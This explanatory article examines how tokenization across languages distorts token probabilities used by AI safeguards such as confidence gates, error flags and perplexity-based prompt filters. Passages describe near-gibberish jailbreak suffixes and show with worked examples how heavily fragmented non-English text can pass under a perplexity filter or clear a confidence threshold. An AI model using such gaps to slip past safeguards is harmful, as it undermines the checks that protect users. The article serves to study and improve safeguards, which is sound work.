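# Tokenization, language and token-level uncertainty as a safety signal

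## What token-level uncertainty is and how safeguards use it

A large language model writes in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, single characters or single bytes. At every step, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule picks one token. Token-level uncertainty is the model's uncertainty about the next token, as shown by these probabilities. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread thinly over hundreds of tokens.

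A model computes token probabilities as it generates text, so obtaining them takes almost no extra computation. Developers build safeguards that compare these numbers with a threshold. A medical chatbot might withhold a low-probability answer and send the question to a nurse. A search assistant might underline a doubtful date. A filter in front of a model might reject a prompt that looks too improbable for a person to have typed.

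The threshold may not mean the same thing for every user. The model assigns probabilities to tokens, and a fixed procedure called the tokenizer decides how text is split into them. A sentence that takes twenty tokens in English can take forty, or two hundred, in another language. The model has usually also been trained on far less text in that language. A confidence of 0.8 may therefore mean something different in Tamil than in English. Research supports three interpretations, and a single paper often supports more than one: that tokenization itself distorts the probabilities, that training data and later tuning matter more, and that a model's internal states still contain information about its uncertainty when the output probabilities fail to show it.

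### How a tokenizer splits text

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE). It starts from a large sample of text cut into the smallest possible units. A program counts every adjacent pair of units, merges the most frequent pair into a new token throughout the sample, and repeats. In a sample full of "low", "lower" and "lowest", the letters l and o might merge first, then "lo" and w, then perhaps "low" and "er". The merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a preset size, which for OpenAI's GPT-4o is 200,019 tokens. The tokenizer then applies the same merges to new text in the same order.

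The tokenizer merges pairs based only on how often they appear in the sample. A common English word becomes one token because it appears millions of times, while a word in a language that barely appears stays in pieces because the pairs inside it are too rare to be merged.

The size of the pieces depends on the script. Byte-level BPE, the usual variant, uses the 256 possible values of a byte as its smallest units, so it can represent any text. But the number of bytes per character varies in UTF-8, the standard encoding. When no merge covers a character, the tokenizer splits it into single bytes, which is known as byte fallback. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Universal Byte-Level Encoding*, call the number of bytes this takes the character's "encoding floor". The floor is one byte for an English letter, two for many Cyrillic, Arabic and Hebrew characters, three for Chinese, Thai and the Devanagari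 script of Hindi, and four for many emoji. Merges bring the count well below the floor for common scripts, but often not for rare ones. With a small vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens that Kim and Jung trained on text in 101 languages, an English sentence averaged 35 tokens, and its translations into seven languages with rare scripts, including Tibetan, averaged 309.

Tamil also takes more bytes per character, because what a reader sees as one character is often a consonant plus a vowel sign, which Unicode stores as two items of three bytes each. *TokCollate* (Variš, Stephen and Libovický, 2026) puts the average at roughly six bytes per written character, twice as many as a Korean syllable. It also found that the tokenizers of Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3 fit four to five bytes of Tamil into a token, so a typical token holds less than one written character. In the Latin-script languages it examined,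 a Llama 4 token holds about three and a half letters.

Variš and colleagues concluded that a language's resource level only weakly predicts its bytes per token, and that the fit between script and tokenizer matters more. Some of the splitting happens before any merging, when the tokenizer first cuts text into chunks. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) point out in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* that the chunking rule that came with GPT-2 treats the vowel signs of Indian scripts as non-letters and cuts words at them.

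### How far apart the languages still are

Fragmentation is the splitting of text into many short tokens. The most direct way to measure it is to count the tokens in a text and in each of its translations, then divide each count by the English count. A value of 2 means the translation uses twice as many tokens as the English. Serval (2026) did this in *The Invisible Language Tax* with 1,997 sentences of English news and their professional translations.

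| Language | Gemma 3 | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5 family) | Mistral Tekken | DeepSeek V3/V4 | Qwen3 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.09 | 1.26 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.31 |
| French | 1.41 | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.58 |
| Arabic | 1.52 | 1.43 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.34 | 1.61 | 1.84 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 2.63 |
| Khmer | 2.43 | 3.24 | 14.32 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 8.50 |

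Differences between tokenizers matter as much as differences between languages. Mistral's tokenizer has the lowest figures here for French and Arabic and by far the highest for Khmer. Hindi's figure is low for Google's Gemma 3 and high for Alibaba's Qwen3. The penalty for a language therefore depends on the tokenizer, so a finding about fragmentation in one model may not hold for another.

Tokenizers have improved since GPT-4, though unevenly. In *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025) found that GPT-4's tokenizer used 334 tokens per sentence in the Odia script of eastern India, against 50 in Latin script. Each Odia token held 0.4 characters on average, so a character took about 2.5 tokens, close to the worst case of three. Arimbur and colleagues, who work for a company that builds a competing tokenizer, report that GPT-4o's newer tokenizer still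 needs 13.7 times as many tokens for Santali, another Indian language, as for English.

Their experiments show why the gap is hard to close completely: when the vocabulary size is fixed, adding tokens for some languages leaves less room for others. They retrained one of their tokenizers with three times as much text for the 44 languages where it still trailed GPT-4o's, keeping the vocabulary the same size. It overtook GPT-4o's in 33 more languages, but lost its lead in eight others, including Greek, Korean and Polish, and got slightly worse at English. Balancing the training text doesn't solve the problem either. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) found that training tokenizers on parallel translations made little difference, while letting tokens run across the spaces between words reduced the gap substantially.

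Many papers report fragmentation as tokens per word, also called fertility, but this figure depends on how words are counted. Thai, Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Tibetan, Chinese and Japanese put no spaces between words, so a program that counts words by spaces may count a whole clause as one word. If a Thai passage has thirty tokens and a single space in the middle, that program would report fifteen tokens per word, while a program that estimates word boundaries from a dictionary might report two or three for the same tokenization.

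Word counts can mislead even when a script puts spaces between words. In *The African Language Tax*, Somide (2026) measured 8.97 tokens per word for Amharic and 1.22 for English on GPT-5's tokenizer, and concluded that Amharic needs 7.4 times as many tokens to express the same meaning. That holds only if both translations contain the same number of words. If the Amharic version had a quarter fewer, the true ratio would be about 5.5. Somide acknowledges that word boundaries are unreliable for Ethiopic script and also reports counts per character and per byte. The study's most telling comparison avoids most of this problem by staying within one language. Bambara, a language of Mali, takes 2.4 tokens per word in Latin letters and 10.9 in the N'Ko script.

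Comparing a language's token count with English can hide how finely a tokenizer splits text overall. Serval found that French needs 1.45 times as many tokens as English on the tokenizer of Anthropic's recent Claude models, which is an unremarkable ratio. But that tokenizer splits all text finely, including English. It used 84,000 tokens for the English news text, while the others used 52,000 to 54,000. A threshold on token probabilities applies to individual tokens, so the same threshold can mean different things for two models, even in English.

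### From token probabilities to a score

A safeguard needs one number for a whole answer or prompt. Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token, in view of everything before it, and $n$ for the number of tokens. The surprisal of a token is

$$s_i = -\ln p_i .$$

It is zero for a token the model was certain of and grows as the token becomes less expected. Entropy describes the whole spread of options at a step, including the tokens that the model did not choose:

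$$H_i = -\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,\ln p_i(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. To get from tokens to a text, one can multiply the probabilities, which gives the sequence probability

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n .$$

This product can only stay level or shrink as the text gets longer, so long answers look doubtful just for being long. The usual correction is the length-normalised probability $P^{1/n}$, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Perplexity is its inverse, or equivalently the exponential of the average surprisal:

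$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right) = P^{-1/n}.$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their surprisals are 0.11, 0.69 and 0.22 nats. The answer's sequence probability is 0.36, its length-normalised probability is 0.71 and its perplexity is 1.41. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would reject this answer if it used sequence probability but accept it if it used length-normalised probability.

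Entropy can distinguish cases that surprisal cannot. The chosen token in the middle position has a probability of one half, so its surprisal is 0.69 however the other half is distributed. The entropy at that position is 0.69 if the other half is all on one alternative token, and 2.65 if it is spread evenly over fifty.

All the scores for a whole text depend on its number of tokens, which the tokenizer sets. The argument about fragmentation starts from this dependence. The same formulas also apply to text the model reads but did not write, which is how a filter scores a prompt.

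### Calibration and ranking

We might want a confidence score to have two different properties, calibration and ranking. Calibration means that scores match how often answers are right, so about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be correct. Ranking means that right answers score higher than wrong ones, whatever the actual numbers are.

The common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort $N$ answers into groups $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar confidence, and average the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, weighted by the size of the group:

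$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr| .$$

The Brier score skips the grouping. With $c_i$ for the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2 ,$$

and lower is better. Ranking has its own measure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A perfect score gets 100% and guessing gets 50%.

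A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time has a perfect ECE of zero. Its AUROC is only 50%, because every right answer ties with every wrong one, so a gate can't separate them. A threshold of 0.6 lets through all the errors, and a threshold of 0.8 blocks every answer. Another model, also right 70% of the time, assigns 0.99 to its right answers and 0.95 to its wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.28 if both values fall in one group, but its AUROC is 100% and a gate at 0.97 would catch every error. The first model still has the better Brier score (0.21 against 0.27, where lower is better), because the Brier score heavily penalises the second model's confident errors.

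Real scores show the same split between ranking and calibration. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen uncertainty methods on several models. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, a set of English trivia questions, perplexity ranked answers better than sequence probability did (AUROC 71.0% against 67.6%) but was much worse calibrated (ECE 73.9% against 52.4%). A likely reason for the worse calibration is that length normalisation raises the scores, even though the model gets most of the questions wrong. On grade-school maths problems, where the model gave only a final answer without working, both methods had an AUROC below 50%, with wide margins of error because right answers were so rare. Token probabilities are therefore a modest signal even in English.

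AUROC measures only how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so equally good AUROC in two languages does not show that they can share a threshold. Suppose right answers in English score 0.99 and wrong ones 0.95, while in a second language right answers score 0.90 and wrong ones 0.60. AUROC is 100% in both. But a threshold of 0.97, ideal for English, rejects every answer in the second language, and a threshold of 0.8, ideal for the second language, accepts every wrong answer in English.

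Mistakes in grading the model's answers can also distort the measurement. Researchers usually use a text-matching rule or another language model to decide which answers are right. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that random grading mistakes at a rate $p$ turn a true AUROC of $A$ into $A(1-2p)+p$. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a true 80% becomes 74% if the grader errs one time in ten, and 68% if it errs one time in five. A grader that reads Tamil less well than English could therefore make a model's uncertainty estimates look less reliable in Tamil even if they were equally good in both languages. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that perplexity ranked among the top three methods in 44% of their comparisons when the grading rule was chosen to favour it, up from 12.5% under their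 reference grading.

### What safeguards do with the scores

A confidence gate accepts an answer if its score clears a threshold and otherwise passes the request to a person or a larger, more expensive model. Coverage is the share of requests the gate accepts, and selective error is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and also lowers selective error if wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones. The operator typically picks the threshold on a test set to hit a target such as "at most 5% errors", then keeps it fixed. If the test set was in English, the threshold has only been shown to meet the target for English.

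Error flags mark all or part of an answer as likely to be false, but the user still sees the text. They mainly target what Ielanskyi and colleagues call confabulation, a kind of hallucination in which a model is unsure but still produces fluent text that neither its training data nor the prompt supports. Using token probabilities to look for confabulation takes less compute than sampling several answers and checking whether they agree. In tests by Ou and colleagues, two methods that compare several answers did best overall, and plain sequence probability did best among the methods that need only one answer. Flags can't catch errors that a model makes with full confidence, in any language.

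Prompt filters instead measure the perplexity of what the user typed, often with a small separate model, and block the prompt if its perplexity is too high. The idea came from attacks in which an automated search finds a string of near-gibberish that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the prompt. Such strings have much higher perplexity than ordinary English. But perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to the model that reads it, and harmless text can also be unexpected if it contains spelling mistakes, computer code, or a language that the filter's model hardly knows.

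### What equal protection could mean

Protecting speakers of every language equally could reasonably mean at least three things. A safeguard could have the same selective error in every language, so that an accepted answer is as trustworthy in Tamil as in English. It could have the same coverage, so that the system serves speakers of every language equally often. Or it could have the same false-alarm rate, so that the chance of rejecting a correct answer or a harmless prompt doesn't depend on the language.

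When the model is better at one language than another, these kinds of equality no longer coincide. Suppose a system gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in English and 500 of 1,000 right in a second language. In English, the gate accepts 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. The table shows how each kind of equality would affect the second language. The figures are invented, and the selective-error column assumes that the score ranks answers equally well in both languages.

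| | English | Second language, equal false alarms | Second language, equal selective error | Second language, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 720 of 800 | 450 of 500 | 310 of 500 | at most 500 of 500 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 40 of 200 | 100 of 500 | 17 of 500 | at least 260 of 500 |
| Coverage | 76% | 55% | 33% | 76% |
| Selective error | 5% | 18% | 5% | at least 34% |
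| Right answers rejected | 10% | 10% | 38% | possibly none |

The last column doesn't depend on the quality of the score. If only 500 answers are right, a gate that accepts 760 must accept at least 260 wrong ones. Only a better model would lower that minimum, not a better tokenizer or better calibration.

Which meaning matters depends on the safeguard. For a gate on medical advice, equal selective error seems the natural requirement, because the harm comes from wrong answers that get through. But meeting it sends two thirds of the questions in the second language to a person, who has to be able to read them. For a prompt filter, the false-alarm rate matters more, because nearly all prompts are harmless and a high rate blocks many legitimate users. Equal false-alarm rates are not enough, though, because a filter may still catch most attacks in one language and miss most of them in the other.

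## The case that tokenization itself distorts the signal

None of these kinds of equality is easy to reach if the same score means different things in different languages. According to the first interpretation of the evidence, the tokenizer causes this difference. Per-token scores divide a text's total surprisal by its number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer. If a text is split into twice as many tokens and its total surprisal stays the same, the average halves, even though the model predicts the text no better.

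A safeguard could use total surprisal instead of the average, but totals are distorted too, in the opposite direction, because real models tend to assign less total probability to text that is split into more tokens. Models also answer questions less accurately when the same text is split in unfamiliar ways, which suggests that splitting affects more than the surprisal scores.

### Two worked examples

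Suppose an English sentence takes 20 tokens and has a total surprisal of 60 nats. That is 3 nats per token, so its perplexity is $e^{3} \approx 20.1$. Its translation takes 60 tokens and has a total surprisal of 90 nats. The model gives the translation about ten trillion times less probability ($e^{-90}$ against $e^{-60}$), but the translation averages only 1.5 nats per token, so its perplexity is $e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$. A filter that blocks prompts with a perplexity above 10 would block the English sentence and let the translation through.

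The difference in token counts can be much larger than threefold. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that the Qwen3 tokenizer needs about ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, for texts with similar numbers of characters. At that ratio, the translation would take 200 tokens, and its perplexity would stay below that of the English sentence until its total surprisal passed 600 nats. Official support for a language doesn't rule this out, since the same tokenizer splits Odia and Burmese, which Qwen3 supports, far more finely than Māori and Amharic, which it doesn't.

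In the second example, a model writes an answer to which it gives a probability of 0.285. If the answer is a single token, its length-normalised probability is also 0.285, and a gate with a threshold of 0.5 rejects it. Now suppose another tokenizer splits the answer into six tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.30 and each of the others 0.99.

| | One token | Six tokens |
|---|---|---|
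| Sequence probability | 0.285 | 0.285 |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.285 | 0.81 |
| Perplexity | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.285 | 0.30 |

The model is as uncertain as before, but the gate now accepts the answer because the five easy tokens raise the average. The 0.81 is a heuristic score, not a true probability, because, as Ielanskyi and colleagues point out, length-normalised probabilities don't add up to one over all possible texts.

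The five probabilities of 0.99 resemble what happens inside a word. Once the first piece of a long name identifies the name, the remaining pieces are easy to predict. The linguist Zellig Harris observed in 1955 that far fewer letters can follow the middle of a word than the end of one. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) bases a measure of tokenizer quality on this idea, and gives the example of "qu" in English, after which only a few letters are likely. Meister's *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, treats highly predictable token sequences as a possible sign of excessive fragmentation, which is common when a tokenizer was not trained on the language. High confidence per token can therefore be a sign that the tokenizer fits the language badly.

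Byte fallback makes the effect stronger. In UTF-8, every character in the Tamil block starts with the same byte, and the second byte has only two possible values. A model that reads Tamil byte by byte can predict most of each character's bytes with little uncertainty, even if it knows no Tamil.

Summed scores avoid the false certainty that averaging gives fragmented text, but they make that text look too uncertain instead. The sequence probability in the second example stayed at 0.285 only because the token probabilities were chosen to give the same product. Suppose instead that a model gives each token of a correct answer a probability of 0.97. If the answer takes 5 tokens in English, its sequence probability is 0.86. If it takes 20 tokens in another language, its sequence probability is 0.54. A gate at 0.7 would accept the English answer and reject the other, even though the length-normalised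 probability is 0.97 for both.

### Comparing scores on translated text

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) provides a real counterpart to the first worked example. It measured the perplexity of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English, on English sentences and their translations into three other languages. It also tested how often the model preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, where guessing gets 50%. The token counts in the table are calculated from the two columns before them.

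| Language | Perplexity | Surprisal per sentence (nats) | Tokens per sentence (approx.) | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.8 | 99 | 25 | 97% |
| Chinese | 32.8 | 278 | 80 | 54% |
| Arabic | 12.2 | 251 | 100 | 50% |
| Russian | 9.5 | 249 | 110 | 43% |

GPT-2's perplexity is lowest on Russian, even though it can't distinguish grammatical Russian sentences from ungrammatical ones. Its surprisal per sentence is lowest on English, by a wide margin. Perplexity fails badly here because short tokens leave few options for each prediction. If a tokenizer split Russian into single letters, guessing uniformly at random among 33 letters and a space would give a perplexity of 34, which is lower than GPT-2's perplexity on English.

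GPT-2 is an extreme case, so the main experiment in *Apples to Apples?* used 50 small models, each trained on a single language. They covered ten languages at five vocabulary sizes, from 8,192 to 81,920 tokens. The training texts, about 20 million words per language, were translations of one another, so no language had richer material than another. The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the number of units it divides by. A correlation near −1 means that the score looks better when a text has more units.

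| Score | Divides total surprisal by | Correlation with the number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (via its logarithm) | tokens | −0.93 |
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Sentence surprisal | nothing | −0.19 (tokens), −0.38 (characters), 0.14 (bytes) |

None of the correlations for sentence surprisal was statistically significant, but the comparisons with characters and bytes covered only ten languages, so they can't rule out a moderate correlation. The perplexity result is more solid because it doesn't rest on differences between languages alone. Within each language, the five models had the same training text and test sentences and differed only in vocabulary size, yet the models with smaller vocabularies, which split the text into more tokens, had better perplexity.

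Bits per byte deserves a closer look, because researchers often recommend it as a version of perplexity that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. For a text of $b$ bytes and $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{bits per byte} = -\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 p_i .$$

Dividing surprisal by the number of bytes works well within one language, because a text has the same number of bytes under every tokenizer. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) used this method to show that swapping the tokenizer has a measurable effect in all 31 languages tested. Between languages, however, it replaces a bias from the tokenizer with a bias from the script. A Khmer character takes three bytes where a Latin letter takes one, so the same total surprisal is divided by a larger number and looks better. Chinese sentences are short in both characters and bytes, so their surprisal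 is divided by a smaller number and looks worse, and the Chinese models ranked last on both scores.

The same biases appear in multilingual models. BLOOM, an open model, has a published training mix of 31% English, 18% Chinese, less than 1% Arabic and practically no Russian. Of these four languages, BLOOM scored best on Russian by perplexity and worst on Chinese by bits per byte. Only sentence surprisal ordered the languages by their share of the training data.

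Sentence surprisal is comparable only between sentences that mean the same thing, and a safety filter has no translation of the user's prompt to compare it with. *Apples to Apples?* also found that the rankings were unstable with 100 sentences or fewer and settled only at about 500. A developer could use sentence surprisal to audit a model before release, but not to judge a single prompt. Even an audit couldn't show whether higher surprisal in a language comes from the model's weakness in that language or from the language needing more information to say the same thing.

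Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, doubt that any score of this kind can compare languages fairly, because a model assigns probability to wording, not meaning, and two ways of saying the same thing can score very differently. They took about 2,000 English news sentences, each with two independent German translations and a free paraphrase of each translation. They called a comparison consistent if all four German versions scored higher than the English sentence, or all four lower. Between 47% and 52% of the comparisons were inconsistent, depending on the score and the model. If the English sentence scored like a fifth German version, 60% would be inconsistent, so for a single sentence the choice of words mattered almost as much as the choice of language.

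Poelman and de Lhoneux also showed that averaging over the whole set doesn't necessarily help. German had a lower average surprisal per token than English in each of the four German sets as originally written. They then regrouped the sentences so that one set contained the easiest German version of each sentence and another the hardest. German came out easier than English in the first set and harder in the second. This shows how much wording can matter, but not what usually happens, since choosing the easiest of four versions for all 2,000 sentences wouldn't happen by accident.

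*Apples to Apples?* replies that paraphrases are the wrong test. "Can you play chess?" and "Do you know how to play chess?" don't mean quite the same thing, so there is no reason to expect equal probabilities. When it repeated the experiment with only the two translations and added sentence surprisal, which Poelman and de Lhoneux had left out of their test, English scored lower than German in every grouping. It acknowledges that including the paraphrases could change this result. This seems a fair reply about how to compare models, but it is less reassuring for safeguards, because a filter has to handle whatever wording users choose, not just controlled translations.

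### What one vocabulary entry does to a probability

The distortion described so far comes from dividing by the number of tokens. In theory, a total should not depend on how the text is split. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of "hello" is the probability of "he" times the probability of "llo" after "he", so a perfect model would give the word the same probability whether it took one token or two. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, prove this for perfect models and then measure how far real models depart from it.

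This is hard to measure, because each model is trained on only one of the two splits. Comparing words in the vocabulary with words outside it doesn't solve the problem, since words in the vocabulary are much more common. Lesci and colleagues used the fact that BPE stops adding tokens at a preset number, such as 32,000. Because this cut-off is arbitrary, the strings just after it are about as common as those just before it, but the earlier ones get their own token and the later ones stay in two pieces. If the average probability jumps at the cut-off, the jump must come from the tokenization. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

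In a model with 57 million parameters, strings with their own token had an average surprisal of 7.72 nats, while split strings averaged 10.60. The difference of 2.88 nats means that having its own token made a string roughly 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7.

These figures show both errors from the worked examples. The split strings look less probable in total (10.60 nats against 7.72) but more probable per token, because 10.60 nats over two tokens is 5.30 each. The same split therefore raises or lowers a safeguard's uncertainty score, depending on whether the safeguard sums or averages over tokens.

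Whether the effect survives in much larger models is an open question. It shrank as models grew from 57 million to 340 million parameters, but hardly at all from 340 million to 850 million. During training, it dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps, then slowly grew again, even as the small model got better at predicting text. The probabilities of split strings also varied more from one context to the next, which would make a threshold noisier as well as biased.

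Lesci and colleagues suggest that this could disadvantage languages with long tokenizations. That is plausible, and the effect could add up quickly. If three words in an answer each lost one nat, the sequence probability would fall by a factor of about 20. But all their models learned only English, and the estimate applies to strings near the cut-off that a tokenizer splits in two, so multiplying it by the number of tokens in a Khmer sentence would not be justified.

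### The same text in different pieces

A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other ways. "Time" could reach the model as "t" and "ime", or as four letters. If a model had learned to interpret text regardless of how it was split, these alternatives would make no difference. Earlier experiments in English found that they made surprisingly little. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the test in 27 languages and on six sets of questions, picking at random from all the valid ways to split each prompt.

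| Model | Average score with the usual split | Relative loss, random split | Relative loss, single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.9% | 23.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.7% | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 74.4% | 9.9% | 20.9% |

The losses are relative, so Llama's 24 percent loss with random splits is a drop of roughly 15 percentage points. Still, these are big changes for a text whose letters stay the same.

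Most random splits contain many more tokens than the usual one, so part of the damage could come from the extra length. Ghosh and Jyothi tested this on a set of science questions, using only alternative splits with almost the same number of tokens as the original. They concluded that the loss largely persists, but their figures support a weaker claim. With up to 5% more tokens than usual, the average loss over the 24 languages tested is about 2.8 percentage points, against about 6.5 for Qwen3-8B with unrestricted splits on the same questions. The position of the boundaries evidently matters in its own right, but the rest of the loss may be due to length, or to the fact that longer splits move more boundaries. The loss also varied widely by language, with English losing 0.1 points, Arabic 5.3 and Hungarian 7.8.

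Ghosh and Jyothi report that languages with more tokens per word are more sensitive to alternative splits. In a separate analysis of individual questions, more finely split questions were also less likely to survive a change of split, but the effect was strong in English and Chinese and weak in Italian and Basque. The researchers left the most fragmented languages, nine in all, out of the main results. Qwen3's usual tokenization already cuts these languages, which include Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, almost into single characters. This leaves little to vary, so the test can fail to detect harm from fragmentation. In Tamil, random splits lowered Qwen3's accuracy from 36.1% to 31.4%, a smaller drop in points than Gemma's (40.8% to 33.7%), even though Gemma's tokenizer handles Tamil much better.

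There is a more basic limit to what this experiment can show. It gives models splits that they rarely or never saw in training. A Tamil speaker's prompt reaches the model in the usual split, however fine that is, and the model has had practice with it. So the results show that models depend on their tokenizers, and more so outside English. They don't show that ordinary fragmentation causes the same losses, and they concern accuracy, not confidence. Ghosh and Jyothi say themselves that they can't separate the tokenizer's role from that of training data. In their tests on questions with short answers, the dependence also weakened as models grew: on maths problems, Qwen3's relative loss fell from 21% with 4 billion parameters to 16% with 14 billion. (Training on varied splits reduces it too, as a later section describes.)

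### One language in two scripts

Comparing languages always brings in differences of grammar, culture and subject matter. Comparing two scripts of the same language avoids some of these differences, and several Turkic languages have more than one script. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tested eleven models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in eight Turkic languages. For four of these languages, they had the same questions in two scripts. Including English and Russian, they tested each model on 14 combinations of language and script, which gave 154 results.

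Galyukshev and Alimova recorded each model's entropy as it wrote short answers, and measured its accuracy in a separate run. Across the 154 pairs, accuracy had a correlation of −0.49 with mean entropy and −0.46 with tokens per word. Its correlation with the spread of entropy across questions was slightly stronger, at −0.54. They suggest this is because a model's confidence is similar across questions in a language it has learned well, but varies from high to low in a language it has barely learned.

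Entropy was higher in the languages that the models handled worst, whereas it should have been lower if fragmentation only diluted uncertainty. In these tests, genuine uncertainty outweighed any dilution, so the reversal seen with GPT-2 on Russian doesn't hold generally. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 was processing text written by someone else, in a script that was rare in its training data, whereas these models were generating their own text. Prompt filters also measure uncertainty on text from someone else, while confidence gates measure it on the model's own output.

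Tokens per word was a poor predictor by itself. When Galyukshev and Alimova used it to predict accuracy in a language left out of the fitting, it explained only 9% of the variance, while assuming that a model would match its average in the other languages explained 44%. This agrees with the title of *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance*. A more elaborate tokenizer statistic, the variation in token length divided by tokens per word, explained 73% when combined with a model's scores in English and Russian. Adding the spread of entropy raised this only to 75%. The statistic clearly helps predict how well a model will do, but that might be because it measures the tokenizer's effect or because it stands in for the amount of training data. A language gets long, varied tokens when the tokenizer's sample contained plenty of it, and the model's training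 data usually did too.

The comparison between scripts was meant to be cleaner, but its results are mixed. Models scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average when Kazakh questions were written in Cyrillic rather than Latin letters, and nine of the eleven models did better in Cyrillic. Scores for Uzbek and Crimean Tatar were slightly higher in Latin letters (by 2.7 and 2.5 points), and for Uyghur, Arabic and Latin script made no difference. Only the Kazakh gap was statistically significant, and its p-value of 0.038 is not very convincing because it is the lowest of four comparisons.

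Even if the Kazakh gap is real, the tokenizer need not be the cause. Galyukshev and Alimova think Kazakh in Cyrillic benefits from sharing tokens with Russian, which the models handle well. That would be an indirect effect of tokenization. But most Kazakh text is in Cyrillic, so the models were probably also trained on much more of it in that script. Changing the script therefore changes both the tokens and how familiar the text is to the models.

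### When dividing by length helps and when it harms

Averaging uncertainty across tokens can make fragmented text look too certain, while summing it can make the same text look too uncertain. Researchers have mostly compared the two measures in English or in translation, and the better one varies with the task, so it is unclear which a safeguard should use.

*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) popularized dividing uncertainty by length. In its tests on machine translation and speech recognition, this improved the detection of errors and unusual inputs in every case but one, where the system copied its input instead of translating it. Copying is easy, so most tokens had low uncertainty. But the longer the sentence, the more likely the system was to fail to copy some token, and uncertainty rose sharply there. As in the second worked example,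 but this time in a working system, dividing by length hid those few informative tokens among the many easy ones.

*Language Model Cascades* (2024) found similar trade-offs in confidence gates that pass requests from a small model to a larger one. Gates that used total log-probability were biased against long answers, while those that used the average could over-correct and pass on too many short ones. Both could miss a single very uncertain token in an otherwise predictable answer. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) reports that even length-normalised scores still suffer from length bias, and proposes a correction, discussed later with the other remedies.

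In mathematics, dividing a solution's total log-probability by its length can remove most of the signal. In *TokUR*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) scored a small Llama model's step-by-step solutions to competition-level problems. The average log-probability per token barely separated right from wrong solutions, with an AUROC of 55.4%, while the total reached 79.4%. A likely reason is that long solutions are more often wrong, either because the problem is harder or because the model's reasoning has gone wrong, so length itself helps predict errors.

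Some scores work better on long answers when divided by length. Another score in the same test, Self-Certainty, had an AUROC of 71.2% with division by length and 23.8% without it, far worse than guessing. Log-probabilities are negative, so every extra token lowers the total and makes a long solution look doubtful. With a score that measures certainty, every extra token can raise the total, so the longest solutions look the most certain.

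*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers. On short answers, the choice changed its own method's AUROC, a measure of ranking, by no more than one percentage point on any of five datasets. Calibration changed more, and in no consistent direction. Length normalisation cut the calibration error from 4.2% to 1.9% on one dataset and raised it from 3.8% to 6.2% on another.

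All this advice relies on length measured in tokens, so it breaks down across languages. If a total works in English because long solutions tend to be wrong, every solution will look long in a language that needs three times as many tokens, including the correct ones. The total may still rank answers well within that language, but a threshold from English would reject far too many of them. The rule about short and long answers has the same weakness. Llama 3's tokenizer needs 8.5 times as many tokens for Khmer as for English, so a five-token English answer takes more than 40 tokens in Khmer, and the rule could treat the same answer as short in English and long in Khmer.

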